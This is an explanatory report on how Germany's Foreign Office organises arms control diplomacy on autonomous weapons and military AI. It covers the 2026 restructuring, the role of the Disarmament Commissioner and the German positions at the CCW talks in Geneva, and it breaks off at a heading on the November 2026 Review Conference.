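# The German Foreign Office and arms control for AI and autonomous weapons

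## Which Foreign Office units handle AI and autonomous weapons?

The Federal Foreign Office (Auswärtiges Amt), Germany's foreign ministry, leads the country's arms control diplomacy, including international talks on autonomous weapons and military uses of AI. Divisions in Berlin share the work with a delegation in Geneva, and the Defence Ministry supplies part of the German position, as Dahlmann (2023), a researcher at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, describes. When the Foreign Office reorganised its Berlin headquarters in summer 2026, the arms control divisions moved into a new security policy directorate, and it is now harder for outsiders to tell which of them is in charge of autonomous weapons.

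An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because an operator picks the target and fires. Most accounts also exclude automated systems that follow pre-programmed commands in a narrow and predictable setting, though experts disagree about the boundary between automated and autonomous systems. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

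### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with a framework and five protocols. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Germany is a party to the framework and all five protocols, according to the Foreign Office. Members can add protocols on new kinds of weapons that worry them, which is why they discuss autonomous weapons there.

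Informal expert meetings on the subject began in 2014 and later became a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group met for ten days in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, according to the meeting page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Under the UN's *Provisional agenda* for those sessions, the group was to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding.

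The whole convention works by consensus, so a single government can block any decision. This shaped the text agreed at the review conference of November 2026. Most of the 128 member states wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and others that have the technology did not want to restrict themselves. After five days they agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told the news agency AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, AFP report in The New Indian Express, 2026).

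The Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, is separate from the CCW. It is a standing forum for disarmament talks of all kinds and has its own membership. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Germany's ambassador to the Conference also leads the German delegation at the CCW.

### The Berlin divisions before the reform

The largest units in a German ministry are its directorates (Abteilungen), each led by a director-general. Directorates divide into sub-directorates, and these into divisions (Referate), each responsible for one subject. Some divisions have desks for narrower tasks, and the Foreign Office marks these desks with a hyphen and a number. The state secretaries, the ministry's most senior officials, rank above the directorates and below the minister.

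On the organisation chart that the Auswärtiges Amt issued on 6 March 2026, arms control belonged to directorate OR, for international order, the United Nations and arms control. Its director-general doubled as the Federal Government Commissioner for Disarmament and Arms Control. One of OR's three sub-directorates, OR-B-2, held the four arms control divisions:

- OR 09 dealt with general questions of disarmament and with nuclear weapons, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Conference on Disarmament.
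- OR 10 dealt with conventional disarmament, arms control and confidence-building measures worldwide, and with "preventive arms control".
- OR 11 dealt with conventional arms control in the area of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), where treaties such as the one on Open Skies apply.
- OR 12 dealt with chemical and biological weapons.

The *Organisationsplan des Auswärtigen Amts*, in a version archived in November 2019, already listed the same four divisions under the same codes.

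None of the four titles contains the words "autonomous weapons", but two UN documents leave little doubt that OR 10 had the lead. The clearer one is UNODA's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) for Albrecht von Wittke, who had headed a division in Berlin since August 2020. The division's title there is an English translation of OR 10's. Its tasks included the CCW, the conventions banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, small arms, and "New Technologies and Arms Control", with LAWS as the named example. (Von Wittke has since become the ambassador in Geneva.)

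The other document, UNODA's *List of participants* (2019) for that year's GGE meetings, shows that Germany registered twelve people. Four came from the Foreign Office in Berlin, all from OR 10. They were the division's deputy head, two desk officers and Marcus Bleinroth, whom the 2019 chart names as its head. The other eight were three members of the Geneva delegation, three Defence Ministry officials, and a member of parliament with an assistant. Both documents are some years old, but OR 10 kept its title until the reform, and nothing suggests that it stopped handling the subject before then.

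### Preventive arms control

Preventive arms control means restricting a weapon before armies come to rely on it. It starts during research, development and testing, when the weapon is still easy to give up, whereas in most arms control governments count existing weapons, such as tanks or warheads, and agree on ceilings. The standard precedent is the CCW's Protocol IV, in which states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they had come into general use.

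The idea suited autonomous weapons well when the talks began. In *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, a study for the Berlin think tank SWP, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) wanted Germany to have a national strategy for regulating these weapons, the EU to play a larger role, and the CCW process to move from discussion to negotiation.

However, the chance to ban autonomous weapons before armies have them may be passing. After the November 2026 conference, Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said that autonomous weapons technology was already in use on the battlefield, according to The New Indian Express. Van Rooijen is a campaigner, and the statement included AI that helps to find targets, not only weapons that attack without further human action. Even on a narrower reading, diplomats are now trying to regulate weapons that armies are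 acquiring, which is harder than banning weapons nobody has.

To regulate a weapon early, diplomats also have to understand technology they neither build nor buy. The Foreign Office has turned to outside experts for this in at least two ways.

The Foreign Office hosts a conference series in Berlin called "Capturing Technology – Rethinking Arms Control". About 190 people from diplomacy, research, think tanks and industry attended a one-day edition on AI and weapons of mass destruction, according to IFSH. They discussed how AI affects the development and regulation of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Dahlmann, by then head of IFSH's Berlin office, moderated the part on nuclear weapons. The subject extended well beyond OR 10's remit into those of OR 09 and OR 12. Such conferences give officials contacts and an overview of the problem but do not produce a German position.

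The ministry also paid for a standing panel of academics, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW). Katja Keul, the member of parliament on the 2019 delegation, wrote in her travel report, *Reisebericht Genf* (2019), that the panel's German members came from SWP and the university of the German armed forces, and that the panel had followed the GGE's sessions from the start and regularly published studies on them. During the August 2019 session, it presented its latest report in a lunch break with the German ambassador present, which was a cheap and fairly direct way to put research in front of negotiators already in the building.

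It is unclear whether either effort has survived the reform. Keul's account is good evidence that the Foreign Office funded iPRAW in 2019, but it doesn't show whether the office still does in 2026.

### The reform of 2025 and 2026

Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul announced the reform to the staff in a video message on 25 November 2025. On the same day, the two state secretaries, von Geyr and Kotsch (2025), sent all employees a letter with the first details. They argued that the core of the ministry's structure had barely changed for a long time, while Europe and the world had changed a great deal. They wanted the ministry to have more effect in security policy, in international order, and in promoting and protecting the economy. The coalition agreement also requires an eight per cent cut in posts during the current legislative period, and the state secretaries called the new structure the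 basis for this cut.

The letter's important proposal for arms control was a security policy directorate. Von Geyr and Kotsch proposed that it combine the security divisions of the old political directorate 2, cyber policy, arms export control, and the whole of OR-B-2. They argued that security policy was scattered over several directorates, and the March 2026 chart clearly shows this. The arms control divisions belonged to Kotsch's area of responsibility and the divisions for defence policy and cyber security to von Geyr's, so the two groups had no common superior below the political level.

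Officials worked out the details over the winter, down to the level of divisions. On 12 March 2026 Wadephul (2026) presented a draft chart and named the people who would run the new directorates from the summer, when German diplomats change posts. Dominik Mutter was to lead the security policy directorate, SR, and also serve as Political Director. Katharina Ahrendts was to lead directorate GO, which covers global order, the United Nations and humanitarian aid, and took over OR's work on the UN. Wadephul gave every part of the ministry a new code to signal that the reform concerned the whole ministry, so anyone following a subject across the summer of 2026 has to match the old codes to the new ones.

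Wadephul counted eleven directorates in the new structure, the same number as in the old chart, so the savings have to come from below directorate level. He wrote that the reform delivered a good part of these savings. Von Geyr and Kotsch had already announced a second phase of cuts that would run until the end of the legislative period. Every directorate must contribute, and the arms control divisions are not exempt.

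The Auswärtiges Amt chart of 21 August 2026 shows the new structure, and staff were using it within days. ATT Secretariat's *List of Participants* (2026) lists two of the German delegates to the Arms Trade Treaty meeting in Geneva, held from 24 to 28 August, under the new title of an export control division, SR21. The table matches old units to new ones. The state secretaries' letter confirms that OR-B-2 moved to the security directorate, but the matches between individual divisions are based on their titles.

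| Subject | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directorate for arms control | OR | SR (security policy) |
| Sub-directorate | OR-B-2 | SR-V-3 (arms control, non-proliferation, OSCE) |
| Nuclear weapons | OR 09 | SR30 |
| Conventional arms control | OR 10 (worldwide), OR 11 (OSCE area) | SR32, with a desk for humanitarian arms control |
| Chemical and biological weapons | OR 12 | SR31 |
| Cyber policy | 210 | SR13, which also covers security aspects of new technologies |
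| AI in foreign policy | KS-KI-A | a desk in EG22 |
| International humanitarian law | 500 | R10 |

Two conventional arms control divisions seem to have become one. Some of OR 11's work may have gone to SR33, the new division for the OSCE, but the titles are too short to tell. Arms control officials now work under the Political Director, close to where the ministry makes its security policy, but their directorate no longer has arms control in its name. Their new directorate, SR, also contains SR20, a division for promoting the security and defence industry and for export control. Before the reform, the desk for that industry belonged to the directorate for geoeconomics.

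### Who leads on autonomous weapons now

The August chart does not show which division has taken over the lead. None of its titles refers to autonomous weapons, and the words "preventive arms control" no longer appear. Little can be concluded from these omissions, because the March chart spelled out each division's tasks, while the August chart mostly gives short titles. The Open Skies treaty and the Conference on Disarmament are also missing from the August chart, although Germany has not given up either subject.

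There are two candidates, and SR32 is the more likely one because it is the division for conventional arms control and the CCW is a treaty on conventional weapons. Its desk for humanitarian arms control also suggests this. Humanitarian arms control means agreements that restrict weapons to protect people, above all civilians, such as the bans on mines and cluster munitions. OR 10 handled both of those bans together with the CCW.

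The case for SR13 rests on its title, which now covers "security aspects of new technologies". Von Wittke's curriculum vitae listed autonomous weapons under new technologies, separately from the CCW. SR13 is numbered with the divisions for defence policy rather than those for arms control. If it has taken over autonomous weapons, the officials in charge of them spend most of their time on cyber security and work in a different sub-directorate from the colleagues who handle the rest of the CCW.

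SR32 could be responsible for the convention and SR13 for technical advice. Two equal leads are unlikely, though, because von Geyr and Kotsch wanted to concentrate each subject in the specialist division responsible for it. On balance, SR32 is the better guess for the lead. A list of participants from the second GGE session of 2026, like the one from 2019, would probably settle the question, since the session opened ten days after the date of the chart. UNODA's page for the meeting has reports, drafts and working papers, but no list of participants.

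### AI outside arms control

Several other units have AI in their titles or a stake in the legal debate, so it is easy to write to the wrong one. Until the reform, a coordination staff called KS-KI-A handled "artificial intelligence and digital technologies in foreign policy". The August chart instead shows a desk for AI and digital technologies in division EG22, which is responsible for economic security, the screening of foreign investments and technology. EG22 belongs to the directorate for EU policy and geoeconomics. SR is responsible for weapons, and the placement of the AI desk suggests that the ministry treats AI in general as a matter of industry and competition. The central directorate, Z, also has an AI and data laboratory, which is grouped with the divisions for the ministry's own computing and has no role in arms control.

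The international law division, R10, is closer to the subject. It took over responsibility for international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how parties to a conflict may fight, from division 500. Much of the argument at the CCW is about this law. Thoni told AFP that the next two years of talks should work out which autonomous weapons the law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate. A German negotiator needs legal advice on nearly every paragraph of such a text, and R10 is the obvious place in the Foreign Office to get it. In 2019, nobody from division 500 was on the delegation. The one official registered from a legal division, Michael Teichmann, came from the Defence Ministry.

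## What does the Commissioner for Disarmament and Arms Control do?

The Federal Government Commissioner for Disarmament and Arms Control represents Germany in international arms control bodies, meets other governments and briefs the Bundestag, the German parliament. In recent decades the Commissioner has been a senior Foreign Office official, rather than the head of a separate institution, and has had a second, much larger job. Until summer 2026 that job was running directorate OR.

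The cabinet decided to create the office on 14 July 1965, and the Foreign Office issued the decree to set it up on 31 August, according to *Beauftragte auf Bundesebene* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), an overview by parliament's research service. An earlier overview from the same service, *Bundesbeauftragte und Beauftragte der Bundesregierung* (Robbe and Hersch, 2010), instead gives a Bundestag resolution and a ministry decree as the legal basis. The accounts could both be correct if parliament asked for the office first. Neither explains why the government wanted the office, but the timing suggests it may have been responding to the negotiations on what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which were getting under way in Geneva that summer.

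### Legal standing

According to the research service, the Commissioner coordinates the government's efforts across ministries on disarmament, arms control and the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction.

The commissioner has few formal powers. In document 19/2270, the Bundesregierung (2018), Germany's federal government, described its commissioners as bodies that support and advise it. Under the ministries' joint rules of procedure, a ministry must involve a commissioner early in any project that touches the commissioner's tasks, including draft laws. The commissioner must inform the ministries about matters of fundamental political importance. A commissioner may sign for the government, instruct officials or represent Germany only if the legal basis of the particular office grants those rights. The Bundesregierung (2026) repeated all this in May 2026 in document 21/6171, an answer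 about every commissioner.

The Commissioner for Disarmament and Arms Control is in a much weaker position than a minister. Ministers sit in the cabinet, and under the constitution they run their ministries independently. Being appointed commissioner does not come with a cabinet seat, as Robbe and Hersch point out. The Commissioner can therefore press the Defence Ministry for an answer but cannot order it to give one.

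The arms control Commissioner works inside the ministry whose policy is at issue and answers to the foreign minister, and so does not act as an outside watchdog. Some other German commissioners do supervise the government from outside. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, whose office is in the constitution, helps the Bundestag oversee the military. That office had 54 posts and about 5.2 million euros in the 2024 budget. The Bundestag also elects the data protection commissioner, who heads a separate federal authority.

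### Who has held the office

The public documents name several holders but give few exact dates:

| Holder | Dates |
|---|---|
| Klaus Peter Gottwald | in office in July 2010 |
| Susanne Baumann | 2018–2021 |
| Günter Sautter | after Baumann; left before September 2024 |
| Vacant | early September 2024 |
| Katharina Stasch | in office by May 2025 |

These documents do not show who, if anyone, was commissioner between Gottwald and Baumann, when Sautter started, or how long the 2024 vacancy lasted.

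Table.Media's *Beauftragte, Bevollmächtigte und Koordinatoren der Bundesregierung* (2025), a list the Berlin news service compiled when the government changed, includes Stasch but has a question mark in place of the new government's choice. Stasch probably stayed on, because the government later used the feminine form throughout when it described the Commissioner's work in the year after May 2025, though it did not give a name.

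All four were career officials or diplomats, unlike some other commissioners at the Foreign Office. For example, members of the Bundestag have often served as commissioner for human rights policy.

### The dual role

In 2010 the Commissioner, Gottwald, also headed a directorate that dealt only with disarmament and arms control. Later Commissioners ran OR and had to divide their time between arms control and the UN. Arms control had therefore lost its own directorate well before the 2026 reform.

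A deputy headed the arms control sub-directorate, OR-B-2. The German terms are confusing because the Foreign Office also calls its heads of sub-directorates *Beauftragte*, the word for commissioners. The research service leaves these officials out of its count of commissioners because their duties are limited to their own units.

As director-general, the Commissioner could assign work directly to the arms control divisions and didn't need a separate policy staff. This also meant the Commissioner didn't have to ask another official for briefing papers.

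### Staff and money

The Commissioner's own office had only two staff posts on 1 January 2026, one at pay grade A13g and one at E8, according to the Bundesregierung's answer to questions from the Greens, *Personelle und finanzielle Ausstattung von Bundesbeauftragten sowie Beauftragten und Koordinatorinnen und Koordinatoren* (2026, document 21/6173). Both posts are below the career track from which ministries draw most of their policy officials, so these two people presumably ran the office while the divisions did the work on treaties.

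The same document puts the planned staff cost of the two posts at 183,304 euros and lists no other budgeted spending. That figure excludes the Commissioner's own salary, which the ministry paid for the director-general's job anyway, and the salaries in the arms control divisions.

For comparison, the commissioner for Franco-German cooperation had five posts at a planned cost of 453,388 euros, and the commissioner for eastern Germany had 43 posts and a budget of 17.24 million euros.

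The office's low cost may have helped it survive. The 2025 coalition agreement promised to cut the number of commissioners by about half, and on 6 May 2025 the cabinet abolished several posts with immediate effect. These included the coordinator for aerospace and the commissioner for information technology (Bundesregierung, 2025). The arms control Commissioner was still on the government's list at the start of 2026.

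### What the government says about the work

The most detailed recent account of the Commissioner's work is document 21/7158 of 14 July 2026, in which the German government answered 18 questions about the Commissioner's first year under the new government (Bundesregierung, 2026). The questions came from the far-right AfD, the largest opposition party in the Bundestag, and the Foreign Office sent the answer.

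According to the government, the Commissioner represented German interests in international arms control bodies, held political talks, met representatives of other states in Germany and abroad, and made public statements. The Commissioner also kept in close contact with ministries, parliamentary groups, foundations, research institutes and non-governmental organisations. The government's answer names no negotiations or meetings and does not mention AI or autonomous weapons.

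The Commissioner hired no external contractors and had no money or staff for publicity. The Commissioner communicated with the public through the Foreign Office's "Germany in the UN" accounts on X and LinkedIn.

The Commissioner also regularly briefed the Foreign Affairs Committee and its subcommittee for arms control, non-proliferation and international disarmament. These briefings give members of parliament a chance to question the Commissioner directly. The AfD had asked when they took place, in what form and on what topics, but the government gave neither dates nor topics. Bundestag committees normally meet in private, so an outsider cannot easily find out how often autonomous weapons were on the agenda.

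The government declined to give details of the Commissioner's meetings and travel. It wrote that no law requires a complete record of the meetings and that compiling one would take the responsible units several days. It could not list the trips the Commissioner had made solely in that role, because the same person was also director-general. When the AfD asked which international conferences the Commissioner had attended, the government referred to its answer on travel.

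The refusal to reconstruct every phone call and working lunch is reasonable. The answer on travel is weaker, since the ministry could have listed all the trips and noted that some served both roles. The Commissioner had the same double role when the Bundesregierung (2019) answered earlier questions about events, foreign guests and invitations since 2015. In that answer, document 19/15607, it also said that it kept no full record of contacts, but it attached an overview.

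### Does the office duplicate other structures?

In the introduction to its questions, the AfD asked whether the office of Commissioner for Disarmament and Arms Control had brought any concrete operational or coordinating benefit, or whether it had created "Doppelstrukturen", duplicates of responsibilities that ministries already had. In the inquiry behind document 21/6171, the party had asked the same eleven questions about each of 43 commissioners.

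The government did not answer the charge directly, but it repeatedly stressed the commissioner's dual role. This is a partial defence, since an office consisting of an existing director-general and two assistants can hardly be a costly parallel structure. However, it also raises doubt about how much the post adds, because the director-general for arms control would have attended most of the same meetings without the title.

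The title gives the holder a claim to early involvement in other ministries' projects and marks the holder as acting for the whole government, not only the Foreign Office. In document 21/6173, the Bundesregierung made a similar argument for commissioners in general, saying that they show a policy field is important, coordinate the main activities in it and represent the government abroad. Foreign diplomats may well take a Federal Government Commissioner more seriously than a director-general, but there is no published evidence on this.

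The AfD also asked how the government measures the Commissioner's effectiveness, which goals the Commissioner missed, and whether anyone will evaluate the office. The government gave one answer to all three questions, referring to the annual arms control report and to document 21/6171, an inquiry about commissioners in the previous legislative period. It listed no criteria or results in the answer itself.

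The available evidence shows that the office cost little and that its holder was active, but not whether any arms control outcome would have been different without the office. A long vacancy would come closest to testing this, but the one in 2024 is too poorly documented.

### The annual arms control report

The best public record of the work is the government's annual report to the Bundestag. The latest edition, *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (2026), covers treaties, export controls, the armed forces of selected countries and the projects Germany paid for. The Foreign Office sent it to parliament on 6 May 2026, under a 1997 Bundestag decision. The whole government, rather than the Commissioner, issues the report, but the Commissioner "closely accompanied" its preparation, according to the July answer.

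Military AI and autonomous weapons take up little of the report's roughly 35 pages. A two-sentence paragraph in the introduction calls the military use of AI one of the most important challenges for arms control. The main discussion is in a section on future technologies, which is a little over half a page long. Its first paragraph lists the summits, UN resolutions and expert networks on military AI that Germany supported. The second covers autonomous weapons in five sentences, and the third describes a workshop in Frankfurt on new technologies and arms control, in which the Foreign Office took part. The CCW has a short section of its own, and the list of projects has a heading for new technologies. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons get a five-page chapter.

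The Bundesregierung's annual disarmament report changed format between its last two editions, which complicates comparison over time. The *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2024* (2025) opened with a review of the year's main events and a calendar for the next, and its first chapter began on page 11. The 2025 edition has neither the review nor the calendar, begins its first chapter on page 7, and puts arms control before disarmament in its title. These changes do not show whether autonomous weapons received more or less space than in the editions for 2023 and 2024.

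It is also hard to tell from the report what the Commissioner personally did. The section on future technologies attributes actions to "the federal government", "Germany" and "the Foreign Office". Another section describes a meeting in September 2025 at which an unnamed female representative of the government called on China to stop producing fissile material for weapons. She may have been the Commissioner or one of several other officials.

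### Who holds the title since summer 2026?

The Commissioner's current role is unsettled. The reform dissolved OR and the post that carried the title, and the Foreign Office's August 2026 organisation chart does not show a Commissioner.

The July answer describes the dual role in the past tense, which could mean that the holder had left or that the arrangement had ended. The tense may also mean very little, since most of the questions were about the previous year. The Bundesregierung wrote in the same answer that the Commissioner "is" part of the organisation of a federal ministry, so it evidently regarded the office as still existing in mid-July.

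If the old practice continues, the title should go to Dominik Mutter, as head of the new security policy directorate. But Mutter is also Political Director, and a third role would leave little time for disarmament conferences. The head of SR-V-3, the new arms control sub-directorate, would have more time for the job but a lower rank than previous Commissioners. The post could also be vacant, as it was in September 2024. The most direct way to find out who holds it, if anyone, would be an edition of the Interior Ministry's official list of commissioners dated after the reform.

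## How does the Geneva delegation work, and what has Germany argued for?

Germany's negotiators on autonomous weapons work in its Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Since 2022 they have called for a ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control, and for rules on other weapons with autonomous functions. In its own papers, Germany leaves open whether the result should be a legally binding treaty. It reportedly joined a call for a binding protocol in October 2026, but a month later the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on much less.

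### The delegation and its ambassadors

An ambassador with the title of Permanent Representative leads the delegation. A different ambassador represents Germany at the other UN bodies in Geneva.

The CCW meets for only a few weeks a year, so states send the disarmament ambassadors they already have in Geneva rather than keep separate delegations for it. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026, is the Dutch ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. Julien Thoni, who presided over the 2026 review conference, holds the same post for Switzerland.

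Albrecht von Wittke took over the German post in 2026. Michael Biontino, Peter Beerwerth and Thomas Göbel held it in earlier years. According to *Ambassador Albrecht von Wittke* (2026), published by Germany's Permanent Mission in Geneva, von Wittke was deputy head of the same delegation from 2006 to 2010 and led the Berlin division for preventive arms control from 2020 to 2023. While in Berlin, he also chaired a UN working group on ammunition management. He then spent a year as political adviser to the commander of the German armed forces' joint operations command, followed by two years as consul general in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq.

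Officials from the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry travel to Geneva to join the delegation for the expert group's sessions, as they did in 2019. The delegates follow written instructions (Weisungen), which the responsible division in Berlin drafts and agrees with the other ministries concerned. The Foreign Office does not publish these instructions. In 2019 the head of that division, OR 10, was on the delegation, so the person responsible for the instructions was in Geneva when the text changed.

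A delegation's instructions matter most at the end of a conference, when new wording appears late at night. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the last night of the November 2026 conference, Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for a newsletter on the laws of war, openly favours a treaty.

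Much of the delegation's other work is routine. In September 2026, at the preparatory meeting for the review conference, the German ambassador had five minutes for a general statement. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of the meeting's first day, shows that the ambassador spent part of that time urging states to pay their contributions on time. Germany had given 50,000 euros that year to help poorer states attend CCW meetings. It had also coordinated the Western group, one of the caucuses through which states divide up posts such as the conference presidency.

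### From a political declaration to a ban

Germany first played a prominent role in the talks as chair, when Biontino led the informal expert meetings of 2015 and 2016. A chair has to look for common ground and keep national preferences in the background, so these meetings are a poor guide to what Germany itself wanted. The 2016 meeting recommended that the CCW's review conference consider a formal expert group, and the conference set one up that December. According to the Dutch peace organisation PAX (2019), the group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations".

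Germany and France submitted a joint proposal to the group's first session in 2017. Reaching Critical Will's archive of CCW documents lists it as the group's fourth working paper. The two governments proposed a political declaration in which states would affirm that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force and keep sufficient control over the weapons they use. A code of conduct could follow later. Neither document would have been legally binding. A declaration was attractive because it could be agreed quickly, as states that refused to discuss a treaty might still have signed it.

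Germany asked for more five years later, when Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) proposed in a paper for the expert group that states outlaw one class of weapon and regulate another. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Von Wittke headed OR 10 at the time and so probably worked on the German contribution.

The change from 2017 was one of substance more than of legal form. The seven governments now wanted an explicit prohibition, but they aimed their paper at the expert group's annual report and its possible recommendations. Others were more direct about the form. The submissions that UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) compares include one entitled "Protocol VI" and another setting out elements for a legally binding instrument. (UNIDIR is the UN's disarmament research institute.)

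### What the two tiers cover

The first tier would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and outside a responsible chain of command. States would commit not to develop, acquire or use them. The seven governments argued that nobody could use such a weapon in line with international humanitarian law.

The second tier covers other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. States could have these if they complied with humanitarian law, kept people responsible for what the weapons do, reduced the risks of error, and retained appropriate human control.

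Human control applies to the whole life of the weapon in the 2022 proposal, and it means something different at each stage:

- During development, engineers and lawyers test whether the system is reliable and predictable, and check that it can be used lawfully.
- Before a mission, commanders set its objective and the types of target, and limit the area and time in which the system may operate.
- During use, commanders and operators judge whether an attack distinguishes between civilians and combatants, whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, and what precautions they must take. A person has to approve any substantial change to the mission, and must be able to switch the system off unless that is technically impossible.

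Throughout, the people in charge must understand the system well enough to foresee how it will behave.

These conditions do not require a person to approve every shot. Some weapons already in service, such as air and missile defences and systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming projectiles, choose and attack targets by themselves. *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (Fersen 2026) takes these examples from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An army could keep such weapons under the two-tier approach, as long as people understood them and limited where, when and against what they fire.

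The ban is therefore narrow. An army has little use for a weapon that its own commanders cannot control, so most governments would lose nothing by giving up such weapons. Nearly all the practical effect would come from the second tier, where words like "appropriate" and "sufficient" leave a lot of room for interpretation. Other states want a wider ban. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Sri Lanka and the State of Palestine both called for a prohibition on systems that target human beings, which the German version does not include.

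### When a person only confirms the target

Another objection is that the ban does not cover systems in which software picks the targets and a person confirms them. They fall outside it because a human takes the last step, but the confirmation is a formality if that person has no time or means to check the software's choice.

AI already helps to propose which people to kill, Rohrbach wrote in *Maschine am Abzug* (2026) when the review conference opened. The US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to media reports cited by The Guardian and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). At that rate, one person would have less than four seconds for each decision, and a hundred people sharing the work would have six minutes.

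Germany's papers of 2022 and 2024 contain no direct answer. The closest they come is a list of conditions for human control, under which an operator has to understand the system and judge proportionality, and so cannot simply click through a list of names. This is a reasonable answer for a drone whose software proposes a target to its operator, since the drone is plainly a weapon with an autonomous function. It works less well for a program that compiles target lists for aircraft crews, because a government could argue that the program isn't a weapon and that neither tier applies.

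In 2025, Germany and ten other European states addressed the subject again in a working paper on the "human element", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In 2026, some delegations still found the group's language on the human element too vague.

### From discussion to negotiation

Germany (2024) restated the two tiers under its own name in working paper WP.13, submitted to the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024. It promised to work towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" within the CCW, and towards regulation of weapons with autonomous functions. It also wrote that any weapon should be developed, deployed and used only within a framework of human control.

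Most of the ideas in WP.13 were two years old by then. Germany thought states already broadly agreed on the substance of human control, even if they preferred different words for it, and it welcomed the group's discussion of unintended bias, including gender bias. It also insisted that the expert group remain the central forum. Austria had just won wide support in the UN General Assembly for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which opened a second place to discuss them. Germany congratulated Austria, but praised the resolution for underlining the expert group's central role and hoped that talks in New York would complement the group's work.

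The argument for staying in the CCW is that the main military powers belong to it, but each of them has a veto. Germany has accepted this trade-off in every statement since.

In September 2025 Germany went further and joined 38 other CCW members in calling for negotiations. Brazil read out their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The 39 states said that the chair's draft, known as the rolling text, was a sufficient basis for negotiating "an instrument", and that they were ready to begin within the CCW. They also endorsed the draft's two-tier structure. The group included France, Italy, Mexico and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or the United Kingdom.

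Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) later submitted the joint statement as an official UN paper on behalf of a longer list of states, which again included Germany. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the CCW, that had said by August 2026 they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

That still wasn't a demand for a treaty. Diplomats choose the word "instrument" because it can mean either a binding protocol or a political document. Germany was just as careful when it spoke for itself that autumn. Its *Statement on Conventional Weapons, UN General Assembly, 80th Session, First Committee* (2025) supported the expert group and urged members to fulfil the group's mandate, but mentioned neither negotiations nor a treaty.

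### The expert group's report

The expert group reached agreement on the night of Friday 4 September 2026, after what Italy's disarmament mission (2026) called intense negotiations. In den Bosch presented the result the following week, on the second day of the preparatory meeting. The United Nations' transcript of that day, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the presentation and the replies.

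The group agreed for the first time on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, though not a legal definition. The US delegate said the group had long been unable to do this. Members also affirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that complying with it requires control and human judgment. They added measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. The group recommended that the review conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how to continue.

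Consensus required major concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Brazil listed some of the deletions. References to the weapons' reliability and predictability, and to the traceability of their use, had been in every earlier version of the draft but were missing from the final one. The language on prohibitions had also become weaker.

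The loss of predictability is awkward for Germany because its idea of human control depends on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do. The report does contain a partial substitute. According to in den Bosch, it requires that people be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect. Mexico wanted a clearer definition of human judgment and control, and firmer provisions against bias, a subject Germany had welcomed in 2024. According to Italy, the text allows people to exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". This could permit a great deal, depending on how states read "indirectly".

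Delegations disagreed on whether the two tiers had survived. France and Spain said they had, while Cuba said the text did not reflect them. France and Spain had co-written the 2022 proposal and had reason to recognise it in the outcome, but Brazil's account suggests that at least the first tier contained less than Germany had wanted.

Germany was still content with the text. Its delegate said that it would have liked "certain additional elements", without naming them, but that after a few nights' rest the text looked like an excellent result, given the many ways the process could have failed. The delegate looked forward to deepening work on "a meaningful instrument" and called the CCW the right place for it. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand demanded a mandate to negotiate at the same meeting, but Germany did not.

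Germany, Belgium, France and Singapore circulated a paper on the options for future work within the CCW. New Zealand praised its wide range. Brazil rejected one of the options, which was merely to continue the existing discussions. Panama was interested in another, using Article 8 of the convention, which sets out how members can propose and adopt new protocols. Such a paper is useful to a meeting's president looking for a compromise. It also let its four sponsors help shape the debate without committing themselves to an outcome.

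### The Review Conference of November 2026

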